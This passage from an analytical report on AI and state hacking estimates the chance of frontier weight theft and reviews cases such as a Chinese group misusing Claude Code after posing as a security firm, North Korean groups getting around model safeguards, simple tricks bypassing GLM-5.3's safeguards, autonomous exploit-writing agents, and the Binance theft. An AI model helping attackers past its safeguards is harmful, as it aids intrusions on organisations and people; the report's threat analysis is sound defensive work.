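The theft was part of one branch of a scenario, so if it doesn't happen next spring, that would be weak evidence against Dean's view of the risk. He also reported a strong consensus, in a poll of people at AI security workshops, that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people, but they also know more about the defences.

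Governments' public statements so far show no sign of a successful theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of distillation, not of copying weights. That accusation would have been a natural place to disclose a known theft, and a company with a stolen copy of Claude would have less need for millions of fraudulent exchanges with it. But the agencies might well keep such a discovery secret.

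### Two near misses in October 2026

On 9 October, U.S. authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September, reported it to the FBI and fired him. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that security cameras showed him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. He pleaded not guilty, according to a November report in the Chinese press.

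OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint charges him with trying to intercept conversations, not with working for a government, and gives no reason why he wanted the recordings. So outsiders can't tell whether this was the kind of espionage Dean had in mind.

A recording device can capture ideas but not weights. Dean treats the two as separate targets and thinks ideas are much harder to protect, because the most valuable ones fit in a few kilobytes and employees can carry them in their heads. Whoever gets the ideas still has to train a model, which takes computing power and expertise. Stolen ideas would therefore be of almost no use to Lazarus Group, but they would help a Chinese laboratory and might shorten the open-weight gap if that laboratory published its models.

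The second incident was a test that Anthropic had allowed under its programme for outside researchers. Cathedral, a security startup founded in 2026 by four former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got into sales, personnel and IT software within that time. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. According to Anthropic, they did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

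The "12 hours" leaves out the days Cathedral first spent trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which Anthropic described to the Washington Post, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else used the same weaknesses.

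The two companies disagree about how serious this was, and both have a stake in the answer. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells security to the U.S. government, so it benefits from an alarming result. Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it did, which Cathedral disputes. Alex Stamos, a security chief who read Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

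An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is fair for office systems, but the failed attempts on Anthropic's own software suggest that its more important systems are harder to enter, and the weights are presumably among the best protected. Still, Cathedral and the Discord group both got in through an outside supplier, six months apart.

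### Guessing how often models leak

A forecaster who includes theft needs to estimate the probability that it happens in a given month. Dividing the number of confirmed thefts by the number of months gives an implausible estimate of zero, because no theft from the three leading American laboratories was confirmed in the 48 months from the launch of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 to early December 2026.

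A better method is to find the highest monthly probability *p* that would still leave a reasonable chance, say 5 percent, of seeing no theft in all that time:

*(1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 6 percent*

Four years without a confirmed theft are compatible with a 6 percent chance of one each month, or about 53 percent each year.

For a middle estimate, statisticians often use Laplace's rule of succession, which first treats every probability as equally likely and then adjusts for the record. It divides the number of cases plus one by the number of months plus two, which gives 1 ÷ 50, or 2 percent a month.

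RAND's count of one irreversible leak, and possibly a second, offers another starting point. If both fell within the same 48 months, the rates come out as follows. The ranges cover 90 percent, using the standard formula for rare events:

| Basis for the guess | Chance per month | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| No thefts in 48 months, Laplace's rule | 2% | 22% |
| No thefts in 48 months, upper limit | 6% | 53% |
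| One leak in 48 months | 2% (range 0.1% to 9%) | 22% |
| Two leaks in 48 months | 4% (range 0.7% to 12%) | 39% |
| Dean's definition of a security level | 2.5% | 26% |

The last row is based on how Dean defines his levels. He counts a laboratory as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attempt to steal its weights in under two months. A laboratory that only just meets the standard has a 5 percent chance of failing over two months, or about 2.5 percent a month if the attackers keep trying. The chance should be higher for attackers above the laboratory's level, such as a state group against a laboratory at level 3, but the definition doesn't include a figure for this. The yearly figure also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, though the chance could fall as attackers run out of ideas or rise as they learn from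 failed attempts.

These figures depend on thefts becoming public, and a state that steals weights has strong reasons to hide it. If the public learns of only one theft in four, the upper limit rises from 6 percent a month to 24 percent. At that limit, somebody would almost certainly steal a frontier model in any given year. That rate seems too high only because such a theft would be hard to hide for long from the laboratories, the intelligence agencies and the press all at once, and nobody knows how hard.

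Near misses suggest a different way to count. In the seven months from late March 2026 there were at least six lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI. Three were the Discord group, the recording device and Cathedral's test. The other three were accidents:

- In late March, Anthropic left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how Fortune learned that the model existed.
- On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The code ran to 512,000 lines, according to Digital Applied, and did not include weights. Since hackers need a harness as well as a model, this probably helped them more than a leaked document would.
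- At some point before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its model menu briefly offered the model to outsiders by mistake, and some developers tried it. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes this, though it is not a strong source.

None of the six lapses is known to have exposed weights. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one exposes them is one in eight. At six lapses in seven months, that is about 11 percent a month, five times the middle estimate from applying the same rule to months. Most of that 11 percent comes from the rule's starting assumption, because six cases are too few to outweigh it. The laboratories surely guard weights more closely than menus and meeting rooms, so 11 percent is best read as an upper estimate.

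For leaked access to a restricted or unreleased model, the rate is clearly higher. Counting only the Discord group, there was one case in the first eleven months of 2026, which gives a 90 percent range of 0.5 to 35 percent for the monthly chance of a leak. Adding OpenAI's menu gives two cases and a range of 3 to 44 percent. The lower ends of both ranges are probably too high, because 2026 is an obvious year to choose only in hindsight, once the leaks have happened. A leak rate isn't needed for closed models that anyone can sign up for, because Chinese AI companies were already using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

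The past rate of theft may also be a poor guide to the future rate. Models that can write exploits are more valuable to steal than ChatGPT was in 2022, and the laboratories are better defended than they were then. A reasonable working estimate of the chance that somebody steals weights is 2 percent a month, though anything from 0.1 percent to more than 10 percent is defensible. The chance that the weights reach Lazarus Group is smaller, because a government that steals a model has little reason to share it, and any combined estimate has to allow for this.

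## What state hackers have been seen doing with AI

Hackers who can get a strong model still need time to put it to use. Benchmarks can't measure this adoption lag, so the evidence has to come from cases where somebody caught a group using AI, and few reports of these cases name the model. The two cases that are easiest to date put the lag at no more than seven months for a Chinese group that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and no more than eight months for a Russian group that used an open-weight model. North Korea's groups have used language models since at least early 2024, but none of the cases below shows a sanctioned group attacking with a model as good as Mythos Preview.

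### Two cases with a known tool

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. The hackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm. They went after about 30 targets and got into a few. According to CSIS, the agent reportedly did most of the work, from scouting the targets to taking the data out, and the hackers probably belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic did not name an organisation behind them, so it is unclear whether sanctions cover the group.

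Claude Code had been available since late February 2025, so the group needed at most seven months to build an attack around it. The model they used may have been much newer than Claude Code, since Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest Claude available at the time, was about six weeks old. The hackers must have started before Anthropic noticed the campaign, which it made public two months later, on 13 November.

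The Russian case is LAMEHUG, the Fancy Bear malware that CrowdStrike thought AI had barely improved. Fancy Bear belongs to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, which has been under U.S. sanctions since 2016. Ukraine's computer emergency team disclosed the malware on 17 July 2025, a week after it learned of infected emails to Ukrainian officials. LAMEHUG sent fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands that came back. Alibaba had published that version in November 2024, so the hackers took at most eight months to adopt it. They didn't need their own hardware to run the model, because they reached it through Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

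LAMEHUG shows how soon a sanctioned group used an open-weight model in a real attack. It doesn't show how soon the group had frontier capabilities, because Qwen2.5-Coder was well short of the frontier. Both lags could have been shorter than the limits, since nobody knows when the groups first tried the tools. But the record only includes groups that adopted the tools fast enough to have been caught already. A group that takes two years to adopt a tool from 2025 won't appear in it until 2027.

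### North Korea's groups

Kimsuky is the earliest North Korean case. In February 2024, less than 15 months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that the group, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, had used language models to research software flaws. This probably saved the hackers some reading, but the flaws were already public.

By 6 March 2026, when Microsoft published a longer report, North Korean hackers were using AI in most stages of their operations. Jasper Sleet, which places North Korean IT workers in foreign companies, used it to invent names, put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and answer colleagues' messages. Another group, Coral Sleet, used AI agents to build fake company websites, set up servers and test malware. It also got around models' safeguards to write new malicious code. People still chose the targets and decided when to strike. Microsoft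 had not yet seen attackers of any kind use agents on a large scale, and attributed this to unreliable tools and operational constraints.

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a use of AI closer to what Mythos Preview does well. APT45, also known as Andariel, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks this gave the group more exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. The flaws were already public, though, and Google did not name the model. Check Point Research found that KONNI, a group linked to North Korea, had used AI-written malware against software developers, a broader range of targets than usual.

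#### Expel and the $12 million

The most detailed account of a North Korean group's AI use is *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026), from the security firm Expel. It describes a group that Hutchins calls HexagonalRodent and believes, with high confidence, to be North Korean and state-sponsored. The group offers cryptocurrency developers well-paid jobs and sends them a coding test containing hidden malware. In three months, it copied wallets that held as much as $12 million. Expel did not confirm how much was stolen, and hardware security keys may have protected some of the money, though news reports sometimes give $12 million as the amount stolen.

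The hackers used ChatGPT, the coding assistant Cursor and Anima, a website builder. They created fake executives with AI-generated portraits, and for one scheme they registered a real company in Mexico. AI also wrote two new hacking tools entirely. Hutchins could tell because the hackers had accidentally exposed some of their prompts and the code was full of emojis, which programmers rarely type.

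Some of the group's use of AI was a response to its targets using AI. Several developers had asked a chatbot to check the coding test before running it, and the chatbot found the malware. The hackers then began asking American models to check their tests, probably to learn what the models would catch. A group with a method that works may still have to adopt AI once its targets do.

OpenAI's report is more modest. It found a small number of accounts, limited use and no new abilities, and said its models had refused the openly malicious requests. Both reports could be right, since OpenAI can't see what the group did in Cursor or with other companies' models. Anthropic had earlier banned the accounts of other North Korean hackers before they could send any prompts.

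None of this required a frontier model. Expel's *The AI threat that's actually worth worrying about from Q1 2026* emphasises that AI lowers the skill such operations need, and HexagonalRodent is a good example. Hutchins says its methods are less sophisticated than those of the groups that rob large exchanges. Expel published in April 2026, about six months after it began investigating in October 2025.

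#### Kimsuky's own machines

On 10 August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running language models on its own computers. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that the programs work offline and can search the group's own documents. The hackers had also collected software for building AI into other programs and were still using generative AI to write convincing phishing documents about investments.

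This is the clearest evidence that a sanctioned group has taken the open-weight route, but it is much weaker evidence of how capable the group's AI was. Ollama, GPT4All and Msty are programs for running models, and people often use them to run small models on ordinary computers. A model the size of GLM-5.3 needs far more hardware. Genians described the group as preparing to build AI into its attacks, so the group may not have reached date C, the first real use, with its local models.

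The set-up also hides the group from AI companies. OpenAI can search its records when a security firm asks about an account, but no outside company has records of what Kimsuky does offline. Genians learned of the set-up only after months of tracking the servers behind a phishing campaign, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. The reporting delay is likely longer for this route than for any other.

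Some of these groups may overlap. MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group* reports that North Korean units often share staff, servers and malware, which makes it hard to attribute an operation to one of them. For instance, the group Expel reported on and Coral Sleet both use malware called OtterCookie. If units also share what they learn about AI, the adoption lag for North Korea as a whole is that of its fastest unit.

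### China and Russia move towards agents

Chinese groups appear to be ahead of North Korea's in using agents. In late 2025 APT31, whose alleged members include two men under U.S. and UK sanctions, tried out Hexstrike, a toolkit that lets a model operate hacking software. The group told Gemini that it was a security researcher. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported this in February 2026 and said it had not yet seen the agents that criminals advertise used in real attacks. By May it had analysed a suspected Chinese group that used Hexstrike and a second agent framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The two reports came only three months apart, but they may describe different groups, so they aren't evidence that a single group moved from testing agents to using them against targets.

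Google's February statement is surprising given the Claude campaign, in which an agent had attacked real targets the previous September. Part of the explanation may be that each AI company mainly sees misuse of its own products. One company's report is therefore not enough to establish when hackers first used an AI capability.

Other Chinese groups worked on getting access to AI models. One used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection, and another tried a script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Banning a single account does little to stop a group that uses such tools.

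The Russian examples in Google's May report are cruder. Hackers linked to Russia sent Ukrainian organisations malware padded with harmless AI-written code to disguise its purpose. In one program, this code checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. Neither this trick nor LAMEHUG needed a strong model.

Reports from the autumn suggest that attackers of several kinds have since caught up. On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a move "from prompting to autonomy", and Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that both criminals and state groups were using AI to automate attacks. By 16 November, GTIG thought that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one AI framework wrote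 and launched exploits without human help. It attacked flaws that already had fixes but that victims had been slow to install, and did not find zero-days.

If Microsoft and Google were describing the same thing, attackers went from experimenting with agents to using them routinely in about eight months, between March and November 2026. Google also sells protection against such attacks, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) advertises that protection alongside the November findings. This is a reason to trust Google's specific cases more than its general claims about a trend.

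### Criminals and the first AI-built zero-day

The first confirmed zero-day exploit developed with AI came from criminals, not a state. Google's May report describes a script that let an attacker with a valid password get past two-factor authentication in a popular program for managing computers. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the script was laid out like a textbook and included a made-up severity score. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini, and nobody has publicly identified it.

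The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but Google told the software's maker, which fixed the flaw. The criminals' own mistakes would probably have hindered them too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw was a logic error in which a programmer had trusted something that the program should have checked. Language models are good at spotting such errors, and exploiting them is much easier than the browser attacks that set Mythos Preview apart, so this case is not evidence that criminals had a Mythos-class model in May.

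In October, ransomware criminals left a server exposed. It held a system in which AI agents carried out break-ins and a person approved the steps (The Hacker News, *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions*, 2026). The target list had an estimated 62 organisations. Criminals can hire, buy and copy from one another, so they may adopt AI faster than states do. North Korea's hackers are also thieves and could learn from the same exposed servers.

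### What the record implies for the adoption lag

The table lists the main cases. A "longest possible lag" runs from the tool's release to the day somebody noticed or reported its use.

| Group | Under sanctions | Tool and release date | Longest possible lag | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese group, 2025 | Unclear | Claude Code, February 2025 | 7 months | 2 months |
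| Fancy Bear (LAMEHUG) | Yes | Qwen2.5-Coder, November 2024 | 8 months | 1 week |
| Kimsuky, 2024 | Yes | OpenAI's models, ChatGPT from November 2022 | under 15 months | Not known |
| Andariel (APT45) | Yes | Not named | Not known | Not known |
| HexagonalRodent | Yes, as part of the North Korean state | ChatGPT, Cursor and Anima, versions not named | Not known | 6 months |
| Kimsuky, 2026 | Yes | Local models, not named | Not known | Several months |
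| Criminal zero-day | No | Not named | Not known | Caught before use |

Two state groups adopted a new kind of AI tool in under eight months, and Kimsuky took no more than 15 months in the early days of chatbots. Switching to a better model of the same kind should be much quicker. A hacker with a ChatGPT account can use new models as soon as OpenAI makes them available to that account. A group that has already set up Ollama can try a new open-weight model by downloading another file, if its hardware can run it. Kimsuky's preparations therefore suggest that it could be using the next open-weight model within weeks of its release.

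The record can't show that this has happened with GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the weights around 28 August, and none of the reports above shows a sanctioned group attacking with them. How much that silence means depends on the reporting delay. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Lazarus Group had used GLM-5.3 in a real attack by 28 September. Ten weeks later, on 5 December, there is still no report. If the delay averages *m* months and varies in the simplest way, the chance that real use would still be secret after 2.2 months is

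*s = e^(−2.2/m)*

and the revised probability that the group has used the model is *s ÷ (1 + s)*. With Expel's delay of six months, the probability falls from 50 to 41 percent. With Anthropic's two months, it falls to 25 percent. Even these figures make the silence look too informative, because they assume that somebody eventually reports every case. For a model that runs on a group's own computers, 41 percent is probably closer to the truth.

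### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The theft was more than four times the size of the previous record, the $1.5 billion taken from Bybit in February 2025. The FBI blames both thefts on TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Experts suspect that the thieves used AI in the Binance theft, but nobody has confirmed it.

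The break-in took almost five months, according to *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). In June a Binance engineer installed malware disguised as a popular AI coding tool. Binance's security team caught it and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned useful things about the engineer and other developers on the team.

In September the hackers reached a software engineer through a fake job offer. At the second interview, they told the engineer to download an assignment that contained malicious code. Binance's security software missed it, so the hackers could enter Binance's systems and swap legitimate tools for malicious ones. They also erased traces of how they had got in.

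From 20 October they used the engineer's computer to take control of two more. By 29 October they had reached the tools that manage Binance's cryptocurrency wallets. They used stolen employee credentials and an internal service that approves transfers to send out almost $400 million. The size of the transfers set off an alert and Binance began to investigate, but the hackers then sent out $1.4 billion in bitcoin. About 50 further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance lost time because it had to invent a procedure for withdrawing access during the theft.

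Binance suspended withdrawals and worked with other platforms to freeze about $2.85 billion. If Binance recovers all of that, the thieves keep about $3.5 billion. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions in the laundering, and found that the money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that pace, going through 12,000 wallets takes three and a half days. Nobody does that by hand, but an ordinary script could, so the speed isn't evidence of AI.

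On Saturday 31 October, two days after the theft, the FBI blamed it on TraderTraitor. On Monday 2 November Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, denied any role, called the accusation "absurd" and said the government opposes all malicious acts in cyberspace. She offered no evidence against the FBI's account, and the methods Binance described match those used in dozens of earlier North Korean attacks.

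Security experts who spoke to Bloomberg believe North Korean hackers may have used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees, according to Constantin (2026), *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. They pointed to the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks, including the Binance theft. The headline presents the use of AI as fact, but the article reports it only as the experts' belief.

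The experts' belief is reasonable, because Expel and Microsoft caught other North Korean groups doing the same things. But Binance's account gives no evidence that the thieves used AI. The only AI in it is the fake coding tool the hackers used as bait and Binance's internal AI tools, which they tampered with. Even if the experts are right, research and fake job offers need only an ordinary chatbot. The theft therefore doesn't show when North Korea first used frontier hacking ability.

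Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, another analysis firm, said North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years. Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, more than one a week. If AI helped, it most likely did so by making so many attempts feasible.

### Black October

So many serious software flaws came to light in the second half of October that some people in the industry began to call the month "Black October". In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, the developer Silcock (2026) listed eight incidents from about one week, including flaws in GitLab, where companies store their code, and in musl, a library that many Linux systems depend on. Somebody had also accidentally posted details of Linux flaws in the wrong group chat. The worst was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. They let an attacker run programs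 on other people's servers and scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The details leaked before a fix was ready, and PHP's developers had to schedule emergency fixes (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

State hackers were soon using the flaws. By 25 October, the security firm CYFIRMA had found a suspected North Korean campaign that used 21 hijacked machines to probe 216 vulnerable servers in sectors including government, banking and aviation. CYFIRMA linked the operator to Lazarus Group with moderate confidence, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026). Three days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell to compromise 24 firewalls and had reached a network tied to the U.S. government. Neither account mentions AI. Groups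 like these can evidently start using a newly published flaw within days without it, so a fast attack isn't evidence that they used AI.

In one case, the attackers did appear to use AI. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied a break-in at a European government agency where the attackers reached password data and two-factor secrets within two hours. Their commands seemed designed to produce output for an AI model to read. Unit 42 first tied the attack to PHP2Shell, then withdrew that claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. The signs of an AI agent remain, but the case no longer connects AI to Black October, and nobody has named the attackers.

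#### Did GLM-5.3 cause it?

The case for blaming GLM-5.3 is that its weights came out about seven weeks before the wave and that CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in Anthropic's tests. The weak safeguards matter little here, because users can remove them from an open-weight model anyway.

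There are good reasons to doubt that GLM-5.3 was the main cause, though. Disclosures should also surge when defenders get better at finding flaws. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners found with Mythos Preview, and the fixes and announcements were bound to follow over the next several months. Researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. On that schedule, a flaw published in mid-October would have been reported to its maker in mid-July, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

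Lambert describes an exponential rise in reported flaws, which fits steadily improving models better than it fits one release in August. GLM-5.3 could still have contributed by helping defenders find flaws. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, when it announced the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Some of the panic also came from human error, such as the PHP leak and the message in the wrong chat.

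The strongest evidence against GLM-5.3 concerns attacks on flaws that are already public. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives the fuller results of Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update, a delay called the patch gap. From those published fixes, GLM-5.3 autonomously worked out how to attack six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing power. This is stronger evidence of its skill than the single malicious web page. The task is easier than finding a zero-day because a fix shows where the flaw was, but each disclosure in October gave anyone with GLM-5.3 another fix to work from.

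AI probably explains much of Black October, but nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 in particular does, or that a sanctioned group used any model to find one of the Black October flaws. The best evidence would come from the people who found the flaws saying which tools they used.

### What slows hackers down

Computing power now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in April, when Lambert guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would cost $10,000 a day. The Firefox attacks cost a tenth of that. A group can also do without its own hardware, as Fancy Bear did with Hugging Face and the Chinese groups did with pooled accounts. Hardware still matters for groups that want to run a large model offline, as Kimsuky seems to.

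With AI, unskilled hackers can get started more easily than they can do the work well. HexagonalRodent wrote whole tools with AI but left its prompts where Expel could find them. CSIS points out that less skilled hackers often can't see the mistakes in a model's output, and the criminals' flawed zero-day campaign shows how missing them can ruin an attack. VoidLink, sophisticated malware written mostly by AI, came from a capable developer who mainly gained speed.

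How much hackers trust the tools is harder to judge. An agent that makes a noisy mistake inside a company's network can end an operation that took months to prepare, and the Binance thieves spent from June to October on theirs. The ransomware criminals kept a person in charge of approvals, and Microsoft named unreliability as a main reason agents were rare in March. Google's November report suggests that this concern about reliability is fading quickly. It should also matter least where failure does little harm, such as when a group tests exploits on its own machines, as Andariel was doing.

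State hackers may be slow to use AI to find zero-days mainly because their old methods still work. TraderTraitor fits Saxe's point that skilled teams have little reason to hurry. It got into Binance through a fake job interview, and no exploit could have earned it much more than $6.34 billion. Such teams could have more reason to hurry if exchanges stop falling for fake interviews. Binance says it has tightened its device controls and wallet checks since the theft. HexagonalRodent changed its methods once its victims' chatbots began to catch it.

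The record gives some support to CrowdStrike's view that mid-level attackers will benefit most from AI because it makes up for their shortage of people. CSIS classes both North Korea and the ransomware gang Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations, as mid-level. Andariel tested far more exploits than its staff could have handled alone, and HexagonalRodent ran front companies and large malware campaigns at the same time.

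The claim that mid-level attackers gain the most is much harder to support. Townsend reports Google's view that AI is giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state, and James Lewis expects countries without hacking units to gain more than anyone. Nobody has measured the gains of all three classes of attacker in the same way. North Korea is also an awkward example of a mid-level attacker, because its TraderTraitor group is among the best in the world at robbing exchanges. Such a group would gain most from help with something it can't already do well, such as finding its own zero-days, but there is less public evidence of that use than of any other.

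## What earlier leaks of hacking tools show, from EternalBlue to WannaCry

State hackers have taken over other governments' tools several times, and the dates in those cases are clearer than any yet known for AI. The best documented case is EternalBlue, an exploit that the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) secretly used for more than five years. North Korea's hackers attacked with it 28 days after it became public. Other groups got American tools without waiting for a leak, and one of them, APT31, had its copy for more than two years before anyone detected it.

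### EternalBlue

Windows computers share files and printers over a network through a system called SMB. Its first version, SMBv1, mishandled certain messages. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice that came with the fix, warned that an attacker could run programs on a computer by sending it specially crafted messages. The owner didn't have to click on anything, so malicious software that used EternalBlue could copy itself from one computer to the next.

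The NSA used EternalBlue "for more than five years", according to a Washington Post report quoted in NextDraft's *Blue Hauls*. A former official called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. Some officials thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft about it, according to the Post's account, which Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) repeats. The agency told Microsoft only after it learned that the exploit had been stolen.

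The thieves called themselves the Shadow Brokers, and nobody has publicly established who they were. They appeared in August 2016, offering to auction NSA tools. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) recounts that on 8 January 2017 the group published a list of files showing that it had EternalBlue and related exploits. Microsoft called off its February round of fixes and repaired the flaw EternalBlue exploited in March.

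| Date | Event | Days from the fix |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue | over 5 years before |
| 8 January 2017 | The Shadow Brokers show that they have it | 65 before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft publishes the fix | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 after |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 after |

For North Korea, the availability lag was more than five years and the adoption lag was at most 28 days, which is less than 2 percent of the two combined.

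Anyone who installed Microsoft's fix in the 59 days before WannaCry was safe from EternalBlue. On 16 March, US-CERT, the U.S. government's computer emergency team, urged people to install it. But its notice, *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), was only a few sentences long and didn't mention stolen NSA tools. NSA officials never told the outside world how serious the flaw was, according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, hit computers in at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017).

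NotPetya, which the U.S. and UK governments blame on Russia's military, came 46 days after WannaCry. It also spread with stolen passwords, so installing the fix was not a complete defence, but many computers still lacked the fix. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack at billions of dollars, while Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's at hundreds of millions.

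### Why WannaCry took only 28 days

WannaCry existed before the leak. Security researchers found earlier versions in a few small attacks from February 2017, which spread with stolen passwords instead of EternalBlue. The hackers already had working ransomware and needed only a better way to spread it. The 28 days measure how long they took to add a finished exploit to that ransomware, which is much less work than learning a new kind of attack.

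Turning the leaked tools into a working attack may have taken less than 28 days. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes many attackers rushing to use the tools, and WannaCry is only the best known of the resulting attacks.

Official attribution took much longer, even for such a conspicuous attack. Within days, researchers found code in WannaCry that matched Lazarus Group's malware. The U.S. government publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, about seven months after the attack, and the UK and other allies joined it. In September 2018, U.S. prosecutors announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Governments may have become faster since then, at least with thefts from exchanges. The FBI named TraderTraitor five days after the Bybit theft in February 2025 and two days after the Binance theft in October 2026.

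### Two groups that had American tools early

Buckeye, a China-linked group also known as APT3, was using an NSA tool 379 days before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec found that Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 with a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an intruder a hidden way back into a computer. An hour later, the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

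Buckeye didn't have EternalBlue and installed DoublePulsar with its own exploit, which combined two Windows flaws. By September 2016 the group had improved this exploit to work on newer versions of Windows. Two of the NSA exploits that later leaked used one of the flaws. The other was previously unknown, and Microsoft didn't fix it until March 2019.

Nobody knows how Buckeye got the NSA's tools. Symantec thinks the group may have captured the network traffic from an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the program the NSA used to manage these tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Symantec found less support for the other explanations, that Buckeye took the tools from a poorly secured NSA server or got them from an insider.

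Symantec published its findings in May 2019, more than three years after the attack in Hong Kong. Eric Chien, a director at the company, told CBS News he was surprised that the group could use the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its exploit until at least September 2018. If that was another group, the NSA's work had by then passed to Buckeye and then to that group.

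APT31 is the more relevant case because the U.S. and UK later sanctioned two of its alleged members. The defence company Lockheed Martin caught an exploit, Jian, that lets an intruder with an ordinary Windows account take full control of the computer. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31. Itkin and Cohen, of the security firm Check Point, later found that APT31 had copied Jian from an American exploit called EpMe.

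The evidence that APT31 copied Jian from EpMe is strong. Both exploits contain the same arbitrary values, including a meaningless piece of text. Jian also has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Americans had a reason to include that code, because EpMe shared a component with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 probably left it in because it didn't know what the code was for. A debugging message in Jian also describes the wrong kind of flaw. APT31 seems not to have fully understood the exploit, though its copy still worked.

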